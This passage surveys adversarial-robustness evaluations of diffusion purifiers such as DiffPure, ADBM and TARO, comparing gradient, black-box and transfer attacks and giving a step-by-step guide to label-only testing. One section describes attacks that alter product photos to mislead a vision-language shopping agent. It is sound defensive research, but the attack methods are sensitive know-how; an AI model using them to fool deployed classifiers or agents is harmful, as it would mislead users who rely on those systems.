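Li and colleagues ran PGD through the whole of DiffPure with exact gradients, using 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step. Over three runs on 512 images, accuracy under attack averaged 45.83%. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so more computation of the same kind would not have strengthened the attack. An earlier attack by Huanran Chen and colleagues also used exact gradients but left accuracy at 53.52%, which Li and colleagues attributed to too few steps or draws.

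Du and colleagues used exact gradients with 100 steps and 20 draws on 510 images, and published the results in May 2026. The main evaluations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are:

| Evaluation | Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, gradients from a shortened copy | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | DiffAttack | 46.88%, or 61.57% on retesting |
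| Li and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, exact gradients, 200 steps | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD, exact gradients, 100 steps | 41.76% |

With about 500 images, the standard error is a little over two percentage points, so chance could account for much of the spread among the three PGD results from 2023 onwards. The groups also used different classifiers and different rules for reading the label. Three separate implementations gave results between 41% and 47%, which is decent evidence that PGD cannot do much better on this purifier, though a different kind of attack could.

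A purifier's measured accuracy depends on whether its label comes from one run or many. Du and colleagues average the outputs of 50 purifier runs, which amplifies the majority result. At the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, averaging lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76%. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, where the attack fools the model on fewer runs, averaging raised it from 70.00% to 77.65%. Single runs are also noisier. Three repeats of the attack on the same 60 images gave accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one run per image, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% with 50.

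On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy under attack to 22% with a ResNet-50 classifier and 34% with a larger one. They used only 100 images and 50 steps.

Exact gradients also helped Li and colleagues identify which parts of DiffPure make it robust. The number of denoising steps contributes very little. A version that adds no noise while denoising kept 41.21% robust accuracy with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with just one, so adding steps mainly increases the computation an attack needs. The amount of noise added at the start matters more. Raising the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02%, but reduced clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

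The purifier's training data matters too. Du and colleagues tested a diffusion purifier trained on food photographs. On CIFAR-10, which contains no food images, it still had a clean accuracy of 82.75%, but its robust accuracy was only 7.65% under an attack using exact gradients. BPDA overestimated its robust accuracy at 36.86%.

### What the black-box attacks reported

In *Purify++*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) set out to improve DiffPure by using a diffusion model that adds noise without shrinking the image and a more accurate numerical method for removing that noise. A setting controls how much fresh noise the denoising adds. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 90.51% with no fresh noise, 93.36% at three quarters of the usual strength and 92.98% at full strength.

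Purify++ lost little accuracy under two score-based attacks on CIFAR-10. Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that lower the true class's score. Against this attack with an ℓ∞ limit, Purify++ kept 91.21% accuracy and DiffPure kept 85.42%. SPSA estimates a gradient by comparing the scores of randomly altered copies, and Purify++ kept 90.5% accuracy against it after 1,280 queries. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their method is "insensitive to the impact of gradient obfuscation".

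That conclusion does not follow, because DiffPure also does well under these attacks, and attacks using exact gradients have since roughly halved its accuracy. Purify++ also kept 83.33% accuracy on 512 images under BPDA with averaging, an adaptive white-box attack, but DiffPure keeps 81.40% under BPDA. Purify++ may well be somewhat better than DiffPure, since it did better in every comparison the paper makes, but these attacks are too weak to show how robust either is.

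Kang and colleagues compared black-box attacks on DiffPure with their own gradient attack. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 83.37% under SPSA and 82.81% under Square Attack, but 46.88% under the gradient attack.

SPSA and Square Attack both need scores. Li and colleagues added RayS, which uses only labels, and theirs is the one label-only result among these tests. They gave RayS and Square Attack 5,000 search steps each. They also tried a transfer attack, with adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The last column gives AutoAttack for the adversarially trained network and PGD with exact gradients for the purifiers:

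| Defence | No attack | RayS | Square Attack | SPSA | Transfer | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.02% | 6.64% | 2.44% | 1.37% | – | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 81.89% | 76.30% | 82.13% | 90.34% | 70.72% |
| ADP | 87.93% | 74.22% | 72.17% | 68.55% | 84.28% | 37.65% |
| DiffPure | 92.51% | 90.92% | 90.53% | 90.33% | 90.16% | 42.2% |
| ADBM | 91.86% | 91.31% | 91.50% | 90.72% | 90.39% | 47.7% |

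RayS fooled the undefended network on over 90% of the images, so the attack was working. With DiffPure in place, it lowered accuracy by less than two points, while a white-box attack using exact gradients lowered it by 50. DiffPure was nine points more accurate than adversarial training under RayS but 28 points less accurate under the white-box attack.

DiffPure's randomness is the likely reason. SPSA compared copies of an image that differed by 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but DiffPure adds noise about 160 times as large and draws it afresh for each copy. RayS, like the Boundary Attack, can be misled by a single label that occurred by chance.

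### When the comparison gives a warning and when it does not

A black-box attack may reveal little about a faulty gradient test, as the history of DiffPure shows. The original white-box evaluation put DiffPure's robust accuracy at 71%, which was more than 25 points too high. An evaluator who followed the usual advice in 2022 and ran RayS or Square Attack to check for gradient masking would have found accuracies of 82% to 91%. The gradient attack would have looked stronger than the black-box ones, as it should, so the evaluator would have had no reason to doubt it.

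Even BPDA, a poor attack on diffusion purifiers, roughly matches Square Attack on DiffPure. The check would therefore not have clearly shown a problem there either, despite an error of almost 40 points.

The check worked for CLIPure-Diff. Square Attack left it with accuracy 13 points lower than its designers' gradient attacks had, a sign of the programming fault described earlier. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing derivatives and reran AutoAttack, the accuracy of both versions of CLIPure fell to 0.0%. The designers' figure for CLIPure-Diff was therefore 88 points too high, far more than the 13-point gap had suggested.

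Drawing on their black-box results, Li and colleagues argue that real-world attackers often can't see inside a model, and that purifiers protect against such attackers better than adversarial training does. Their figures support this for an attacker who has a few thousand queries and doesn't adapt to the noise. The claim is weaker for an attacker who repeats queries, and weaker still for one who has a similar purifier.

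### ADBM's own defence

DiffPure uses a diffusion model trained to generate images, without adversarial examples. ADBM retrains that model for purification. In ordinary training, the network receives an image with random noise added and learns to predict the noise, so that subtracting the prediction recovers the image. ADBM adds an adversarial change to the image before the noise, and the network learns to predict the noise plus a scaled copy of that change. Subtracting the prediction should then remove both.

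Li and colleagues prove that a single denoising step would recover the clean image exactly if the training loss were zero, which never happens in practice. Against attacks using exact gradients with perturbations of up to 8/255, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. Each figure varies by about two points between repeats, so the gain is probably real but modest.

Purifiers do better than adversarial training against types of perturbation that neither defence was trained on. ADBM and an adversarially trained network were both trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations. At an ℓ2 limit of 1, ADBM kept 63.3% accuracy under an attack with exact gradients, while the adversarially trained network kept 28.98% under AutoAttack. ADBM has also been tested against a wider range of attacks than most purifiers, including RayS, Square Attack, SPSA, DeepFool and Carlini & Wagner. PGD with exact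 gradients was the strongest.

### Low-frequency changes and DiffBreak

Most attacks on purifiers limit how much each pixel may change. In *DiffBreak* (2025), Andre Kassis, Urs Hengartner and Yaoliang Yu instead limited the change with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing the features that a neural network extracts from them. Their attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes, in which large areas of the image become slightly lighter or darker together.

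Wesego and Rooshenas ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps and 20 noise draws, in three trials of 64 images. Accuracy under attack was 0.0% for both a one-step denoising purifier and a version of DiffPure built on EDM, the newer family of diffusion models that Purify++ uses.

A rough calculation shows why smooth changes survive purification. In the earlier example, DiffPure's noise of about 0.32 is much larger than a change of 0.06, the 8/255 limit, to any single pixel. But over a block of 8 × 8 pixels, the noise mostly cancels and its average has a typical size of only 0.04, while the average change is still 0.06 if the attacker moves all 64 pixels the same way. The denoiser then has no good basis for removing the change, because the shapes and shading of the original picture stand out from the noise in the same way.

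The 0.0% is not comparable to the 42% from PGD because LPIPS and the ℓ∞ limit allow different images. A smooth change that scores well on LPIPS may move many pixels by more than 8/255. *DiffBreak* therefore shows that DiffPure fails completely against one kind of inconspicuous change, but not that its robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* makes the same point about the limit and reports that its own attack does better than DiffBreak under the same LPIPS bound.

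### TARO's reply

TARO, Wesego and Rooshenas's own purifier, is an attempt to survive such attacks. Instead of adding noise once and removing it, TARO adjusts the image in several rounds. In each round it makes two noisy copies, one with little noise and one with a lot, and denoises both. The low-noise result u_fine keeps the details of the image but may keep some of the attack. The high-noise result u_coarse loses more of both. TARO then moves the image towards

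target = u_coarse + γ · (u_fine − u_coarse).

If γ is 1, the target is the fine estimate. In the paper's tests at 8/255, the best value was 1.5, which puts the target past the fine estimate. At that value, a pixel with a coarse estimate of 0.40 and a fine estimate of 0.50 would get a target of 0.55. With γ at 3, robust accuracy dropped from 87.04% to 55.79%.

A second version, TARO-2-AA, adds a network that has learnt what adversarial changes typically look like. That network comes from AAOpt, the same researchers' earlier purifier. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with a limit of 8/255 for the first three attacks:

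| Attack | AAOpt | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA, 50 steps, 15 draws | 91.36% | 88.90% | 92.49% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 20 draws, approximate gradients | 85.12% | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| AutoAttack through the whole process | 85.54% | 71.09% | 87.50% |
| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack | 85.41% | – | 90.10% |

These figures are much higher than DiffPure's, and some of the tests are serious. The AutoAttack run differentiated through every round of the purifier, including the second derivatives whose omission had made CLIPure look more robust than it was. Wesego and Rooshenas also removed a step that stops part of the gradient inside TARO, to check that it was not the source of the robustness, and accuracy under PGD changed by less than two points.

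There are still reasons to expect stronger attacks to lower these figures. The PGD test used an approximate gradient and a tenth as many steps as Li and colleagues used on DiffPure. Plain TARO-2 lost 17 points once the attack could differentiate through the whole process, and DiffPure's decline began the same way. TARO-2-AA held up, but that test used only 128 images, and AutoAttack was the weaker attack in both comparisons on DiffPure that used its full version. The natural next attack would be PGD with exact gradients and a few hundred steps. The paper also lists no label-only search. Such a search could expose an error in the gradients, as Square Attack did with CLIPure, although a failed one would add little evidence.

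### An attack computed on someone else's purifier

The black-box attacks above either searched with queries or used an undefended classifier as a surrogate. In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities* instead used a small diffusion purifier as the surrogate in the transfer experiment described earlier. Its attack, PGDTransfer, is PGD with averaging and does not query the target before the final attempt.

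At a limit of 4/255, the attack fooled the classifier on an average of 80.4% of images across eight purifiers. Three were simple filters or JPEG compression, and the other five, including DiffPure, used diffusion. The success rate against DiffPure was lower than average, at the 63.6% reported earlier. Li and colleagues' transfer attack barely lowered DiffPure's accuracy, even with twice the limit. This difference is mostly due to the substitute model used to compute the changes. Denoising removes most of a change computed on a classifier alone, because the change was not optimized to survive it, whereas a change computed through one diffusion purifier tends to survive others.

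To avoid inflating the result, the paper used a single substitute and counted only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack. It also kept the perturbation limit small, since large changes can damage an image enough to confuse any model. But every purifier was paired with the same classifier, so the attacker effectively knew the target's classifier exactly. The 80.4% therefore measures how well attacks transfer between purifiers, and an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse. The paper argues that the shared classifier can't fully explain the result, because attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers.

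PGDTransfer is deliberately simple, but according to the paper it did better than several attacks designed specifically for purifiers. One of those, DiffPGD, uses a similar substitute but does not average over the noise. BPDA with averaging does not use the real gradients. If the comparison is right, combining real gradients with averaging matters more than adding elaborate features to the attack.

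The result also weakens the case for choosing a purifier at random from a pool, because that defence relies on the purifiers having different weaknesses. If one image fools most of them, the choice makes little difference. The eight targets did not include ADBM or TARO, so it is not yet known how well the attack transfers to purifiers with a different training method or an optimisation loop.

### Purifiers in front of agents

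In November 2026, Lin and colleagues extended these evaluations from small classifiers to AI agents that read screens. Their shopping agent, introduced earlier, runs on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B and chooses among five products. The attacker alters the photograph of a wrong product. For each page, they prepared eight alterations using the undefended model and counted only the most damaging one. Some were designed to survive the compression and resizing that a website might apply.

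A diffusion purifier with four denoising steps kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 pages and lowered accuracy on clean pages by three points. Among the settings of JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and added noise that lowered clean accuracy by no more than three points, the best kept 40.0%. JPEG at a very low quality kept 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points. With only 60 pages, the 95% interval for the purifier runs from 76.7% to 92.5%, but the gap between it and the other methods is too large to be due to chance.

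The attackers in that comparison knew the agent's model but nothing about the purifier. The 57.5% that Lin and colleagues report for attackers who optimise through a purifier is a better guide to what happens once the defence becomes known. Attackers may not need to know the defence exactly. In a separate test on questions about text in photographs, with a limit of 8/255, JPEG at quality 20 kept 70.6% when the attacker had prepared for qualities between 60 and 95, and 58.5% when the attacker added a change prepared for qualities from 10 to 95.

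Using purifiers with agents also raises problems that tests on CIFAR-10 can't show. Diffusion purifiers usually shrink an image to 256 × 256 pixels first. On photographs of text, this alone lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points, because small letters became unreadable. Purifying the photograph in overlapping tiles at its original size reduced the loss to 4.0 points, with a vote over 20 purifier runs. Some purifiers estimate an attack's location or strength and add noise accordingly. On the shop pages, this gave no more robustness than using the same amount of noise everywhere.

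For the attack through the purifier, Lin and colleagues ran 60 steps, with BPDA where needed, and used a 180-step run to see whether the attack had converged. They also checked for gradient masking by testing that accuracy didn't rise as the perturbation limit grew. Any change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so a rise would mean the attack was missing changes that work. The check is sensible, but it compares a gradient attack only with itself, and an attack that is equally weak at every limit would pass. A label-only attack, with the agent's choice of product as the label, would be a more independent test.

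## How to run a label-only test on a purifier

When a label-only attack fails against a purifier, either the purifier is robust or the evaluator ran the attack badly. Most of the work in the test is telling these two explanations apart.

### Setting up the attack

Each query should go through the same steps as a user's image: any resizing or cropping, the purifier, the classifier, and any vote over several runs. Attacking the classifier alone and then purifying the finished image is a transfer attack, which diffusion purifiers usually withstand. The perturbation limit applies to the submitted image, before any resizing.

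The attack also has to minimise the distance used in the defence's claim, whether ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Carlini and colleagues point out that adversarial examples outside the stated limit may be worth publishing but do not break the defence, because its designers never claimed robustness to them.

### Running controls first

The first run should attack the classifier without its purifier, using the same images, settings and query budget as the main test. If the attack fails on most of those images, its failure against the purifier is very weak evidence that the purifier works. In the PuriDefense experiments, HopSkipJump did little damage even to the undefended network.

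Carlini and colleagues recommend removing only the parts of a defence that are supposed to provide security, and keeping the rest. They also suggest weakening the defence to check that the attack then succeeds. Diffusion purifiers make this easy, because the evaluator can turn down the noise. A full set of controls would attack these models in order:

1. The classifier alone.
2. The classifier with the defence's resizing and rounding, but no purifier.
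3. The purifier with very little noise and fixed random numbers.
4. The purifier with its normal noise and fixed random numbers.
5. The real defence, with new random numbers for every query.

The stage at which the attack first fails suggests the cause. A failure at the second stage is not caused by purification. If the attack works at the fourth stage but fails at the fifth, randomness is the obstacle, and an attack such as PopSkipJump may do better.

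### Preprocessing that wastes queries

Failures at the second stage are common, because even a deterministic preprocessing step can erase the small changes that a label-only attack relies on. To estimate a direction, HopSkipJump displaces a CIFAR-10 image by 1/3,072 of its ℓ2 distance from the original. At a distance of 0.5, this moves a typical pixel value by less than a thousandth of a brightness level. If the defence rounds pixels to whole levels, only about two of the image's 3,072 values change, so the label carries almost no information about the direction the attack tried.

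Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much this costs an attacker. They attacked a ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 5,000 queries per image. These are mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted HopSkipJump, with the best settings they found for each attack:

| Step before the classifier | Standard attack | Attack that accounts for the step |
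|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels (nearest pixel) | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| SwinIR, a neural-network denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

An evaluator who ran only the standard attack would have concluded that JPEG makes the classifier about two and a half times harder to fool. It actually made the classifier easier to fool for an attacker who took it into account. (The SwinIR test used smaller images, so its distances are not comparable with the other rows.)

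The resizing result follows from geometry. Nearest-pixel resizing keeps about one pixel in 21, but the standard attack changes every pixel. Changing the discarded pixels multiplies the ℓ2 distance by about √21 ≈ 4.6, and 3.6 × 4.6 is about 16.5, the distance in the table. Sitawarin and colleagues explain the cropping result in the same way.

To get around resizing, the attack alters the small, resized image directly. It then finds the smallest change to the large image that makes it resize to the altered small one. With nearest-pixel resizing, it does this by copying the altered pixels back to their original positions in the large image.

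Rounding and JPEG need a different method because the attack can't search freely among images that are already rounded or compressed. For a preprocessing step t, current image x and random direction u, the attack computes t(x + αu) on its own copy of the preprocessor and submits the result. It then takes the changes that survive preprocessing, t(x + αu) − t(x), scales them to length 1 and averages them, whereas HopSkipJump would average the original directions u. Finally, it multiplies this estimate by the preprocessor's Jacobian, as in the chain rule, to find how to change x.

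That last step reintroduces a gradient. If a purifier masks its gradients, this attack may fail for the same reason as PGD, so its failure provides less independent evidence of robustness than the failure of a plain label-only attack would. Any adversarial example it finds still counts as a successful attack.

The method also assumes that applying t twice gives the same result as applying it once, so that the classifier receives the intended image. Rounding meets this condition, but DiffPure does not, since each run changes the image again. SwinIR doesn't meet it either, and the attack recovered only part of the loss against it. Sitawarin and colleagues also adapted an older label-only attack, from *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, to other preprocessors. It reached a distance of 2.7 on JPEG and 55.0 on SwinIR, the latter more than twice the distance of the standard attack.

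Settings can matter as much as the choice of attack. With 8-bit rounding, which any image file involves, standard HopSkipJump's mean distance was 29.1 with the default step-size setting and 5.0 with the best one. Raising that setting from 10 to between 1,000 and 10,000 almost always helped. Evaluators should try several settings on a few images before starting the main test. The paper's headline figure of a sevenfold loss from preprocessing also appears to come from the default setting, since the loss from resizing was about 4.5-fold with the paper's best settings.

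### Starting points and query budget

Several starting points per image guard against local minima. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended in two different minima. The starts should include some noise images, some photographs from other classes, and perhaps an adversarial example that a gradient attack found with a larger perturbation limit. If the purifier is random, the evaluator should submit each start about ten times to check that its wrong label was not luck. RayS always starts by brightening the whole image, so the evaluator has to supply it with other patterns of signs.

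During each run, the evaluator records the smallest distance found so far and plots the median over all images against the number of queries. If the curve is still falling at the end, the attack needed more queries. The evaluator then doubles the query budget and checks whether the median distance or the number of broken images changes. Carlini and colleagues consider more than 100,000 queries per image normal for a black-box attack.

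Doubling the query budget only once, early in a run, can be misleading. In the HopSkipJump experiments on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack barely improved between 1,000 and 5,000 queries but improved greatly by 20,000. The control run helps because it shows roughly how many queries the attack needs to converge on a model it can break.

Even a flat curve doesn't prove that the attack found the closest adversarial examples. Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump that searches fewer dimensions, with up to 50,000 queries, and its distances levelled off after about 10,000. But on JPEG, the standard version levelled off about 2.5 times as far from the original image as the version that accounted for the compression.

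Too small a query budget can also exaggerate how much a purifier helps. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench* that images far from the decision boundary take more queries to attack. A purifier that moves the boundary slightly farther from the images may therefore protect many of them at 2,000 queries but few at 50,000.

A second plot, of accuracy against distance, needs no extra queries when the attack minimises distance. An ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that distance, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Higher accuracy at that distance means the attack is at fault.

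### Testing the finished images again

With a random purifier, the label that ended the search may have been due to chance. The evaluator should submit each finished image again, perhaps 20 times, with new random numbers, and apply a success rule chosen before the test.

Images exactly on the boundary fool the model only about half the time, so it makes sense to use the rest of the allowed change. If the attack stops at an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 and the limit is 0.5, multiplying the change by 5/3 moves the image to the limit in the same direction, where it will often fool the purifier more reliably. The image may also cross back into the correct class if the boundary curves, so the evaluator should try several distances. The final 20 runs must come after the distance is chosen, because picking the best of several noisy results overstates its success rate.

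### What the test costs

If a purifier takes 100 denoising steps, each query runs the denoising network 100 times, so 25,000 queries require 2.5 million evaluations per image. A gradient attack with Lee and Kim's settings, 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step, requires 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 evaluations, each with a backward pass.

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradient attack takes about as much as 1.2 million forward evaluations, or 1.6 million if checkpointing recomputes every step. A single label-only run takes about 1.6 to 2.1 times as much computation as the gradient attack. Five starts with 50,000 queries each need 25 million evaluations per image. That takes about seven hours per image, or two weeks for 50 images, on a graphics card that runs the denoiser 1,000 times a second.

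Some purifiers make this impractical. Lee and Kim's own defence purifies each CIFAR-10 image eight times in succession, using 470 denoising steps in total, and combines ten of these runs into one answer. One query therefore takes 4,700 denoising steps, and 25,000 queries take 117.5 million. Räber and colleagues report that on ImageNet this defence took over an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card. At that speed, 25,000 queries for a single image would take more than ten days.

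By contrast, CRDR, the compression purifier that Räber and colleagues studied, took 1.5 seconds per 100 images, and the classifier took another half second. The same 25,000 queries would take a little over eight minutes. CRDR is also deterministic, so it is a much better candidate for a label-only test than most diffusion purifiers.

Label-only attacks save memory because they don't store intermediate results for a backward pass. Lee and Kim could differentiate through at most 20 denoising steps with 40 GB of memory, while a label-only attack can query a purifier with any number of steps.

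An evaluator can reduce the computation in two ways. The first is to skip images that the gradient attack has already broken, since another success on them would not change the combined robust accuracy. The second is to search on a shortened purifier and test only the finished images on the full one. With five denoising steps instead of 100, the 25,000 queries need 125,000 evaluations. An image that succeeds against the full purifier is still a valid adversarial example, but a failure is weaker evidence of robustness because the search used a different model.

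### How many images

High costs tempt evaluators to use few images. If n images give a robust accuracy of p, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 30 of 50 images still classified correctly, this is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about seven percentage points. The table shows what larger samples would achieve, with one start and 25,000 queries per image on the 100-step purifier:

| Images | Denoiser evaluations | Measured accuracy | 95% interval |
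|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 million | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 250 million | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 500 | 1.25 billion | 60% | 56% to 64% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 billion | 60% | 57% to 63% |

A test on 50 images can't rank two purifiers whose robust accuracies differ by ten percentage points. The confidence intervals also account only for sampling error in the choice of images, so if the attack is weak, the true robust accuracy could be far below the interval.

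Small samples are more useful for checking a gradient attack, because a single confirmed adversarial example proves that the gradient attack missed something. If a label-only attack can break 5% of the images that survived PGD, testing 50 of them has a 92% chance of finding at least one that it breaks. If the attack breaks none of the 50, the rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. When computation is limited, testing 50 images with enough queries is therefore better than testing 500 with too few.

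### What to report

Readers can interpret a success rate only if they know what counted as a success. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, list three conditions that a paper may impose: the label must be wrong, the attack must stay within a query budget, and the change to the image must stay within a limit. They compare two score-based attacks on the same ImageNet network. The reported success rates were 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, but only Square Attack had to limit the change. Of the seven decision-based attacks in their survey, only QEBA and SurFree had reported success rates under all three conditions.

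A complete report on a label-only test might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Defence | Diffusion purifier, 100 denoising steps, one run per label, new noise for every query |
| Attack | HopSkipJump, ℓ2 version, with the software's version number |
| Settings | Every value that differs from the default, and how the evaluator chose it |
| Limit | ℓ2 distance of 0.5 on the submitted image |
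| Budget | 50,000 queries per start, including those for binary searches |
| Starting points | Five per image: two of noise, three photographs from other classes |
| Success rule | Wrong label on more than half of 20 new runs |
| Control | Share of images broken on the undefended classifier with the same budget |
| Results | Clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack, and accuracy under all attacks combined image by image |

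The combined figure should include the gradient attacks. Publishing the outcome for each image, and ideally the finished images, lets other researchers add their own attacks to the figure later.

The version number matters because implementations and their defaults change. Sitawarin and colleagues identify the exact revision of Foolbox that they used. The report should also state what the attacker could see, since researchers use "black-box" in different ways. Räber and colleagues use it for an attacker who is unaware of the purifier but may still use the classifier's gradients, so their black-box results are not label-only results. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long table of near-duplicates.

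### Software

Foolbox includes the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, and is enough for a basic test. BlackboxBench has a much wider choice, with 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks, plus modules for adding defences and measuring results. Zheng and colleagues used it to run 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, and they keep a public leaderboard. The strongest decision-based attack in their tests was CISA.

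BlackboxBench splits every decision-based attack into the same four steps: choosing a starting image, querying the model, proposing a change, and deciding whether to accept it. This makes it easier to adapt an attack to a purifier, for instance by supplying different starting images or by using the majority result of several queries to decide whether to accept a change. The attacks that Zheng and colleagues describe date from 2017 to 2023, so newer ones such as DPAttack and GuidedRay may need their own code.
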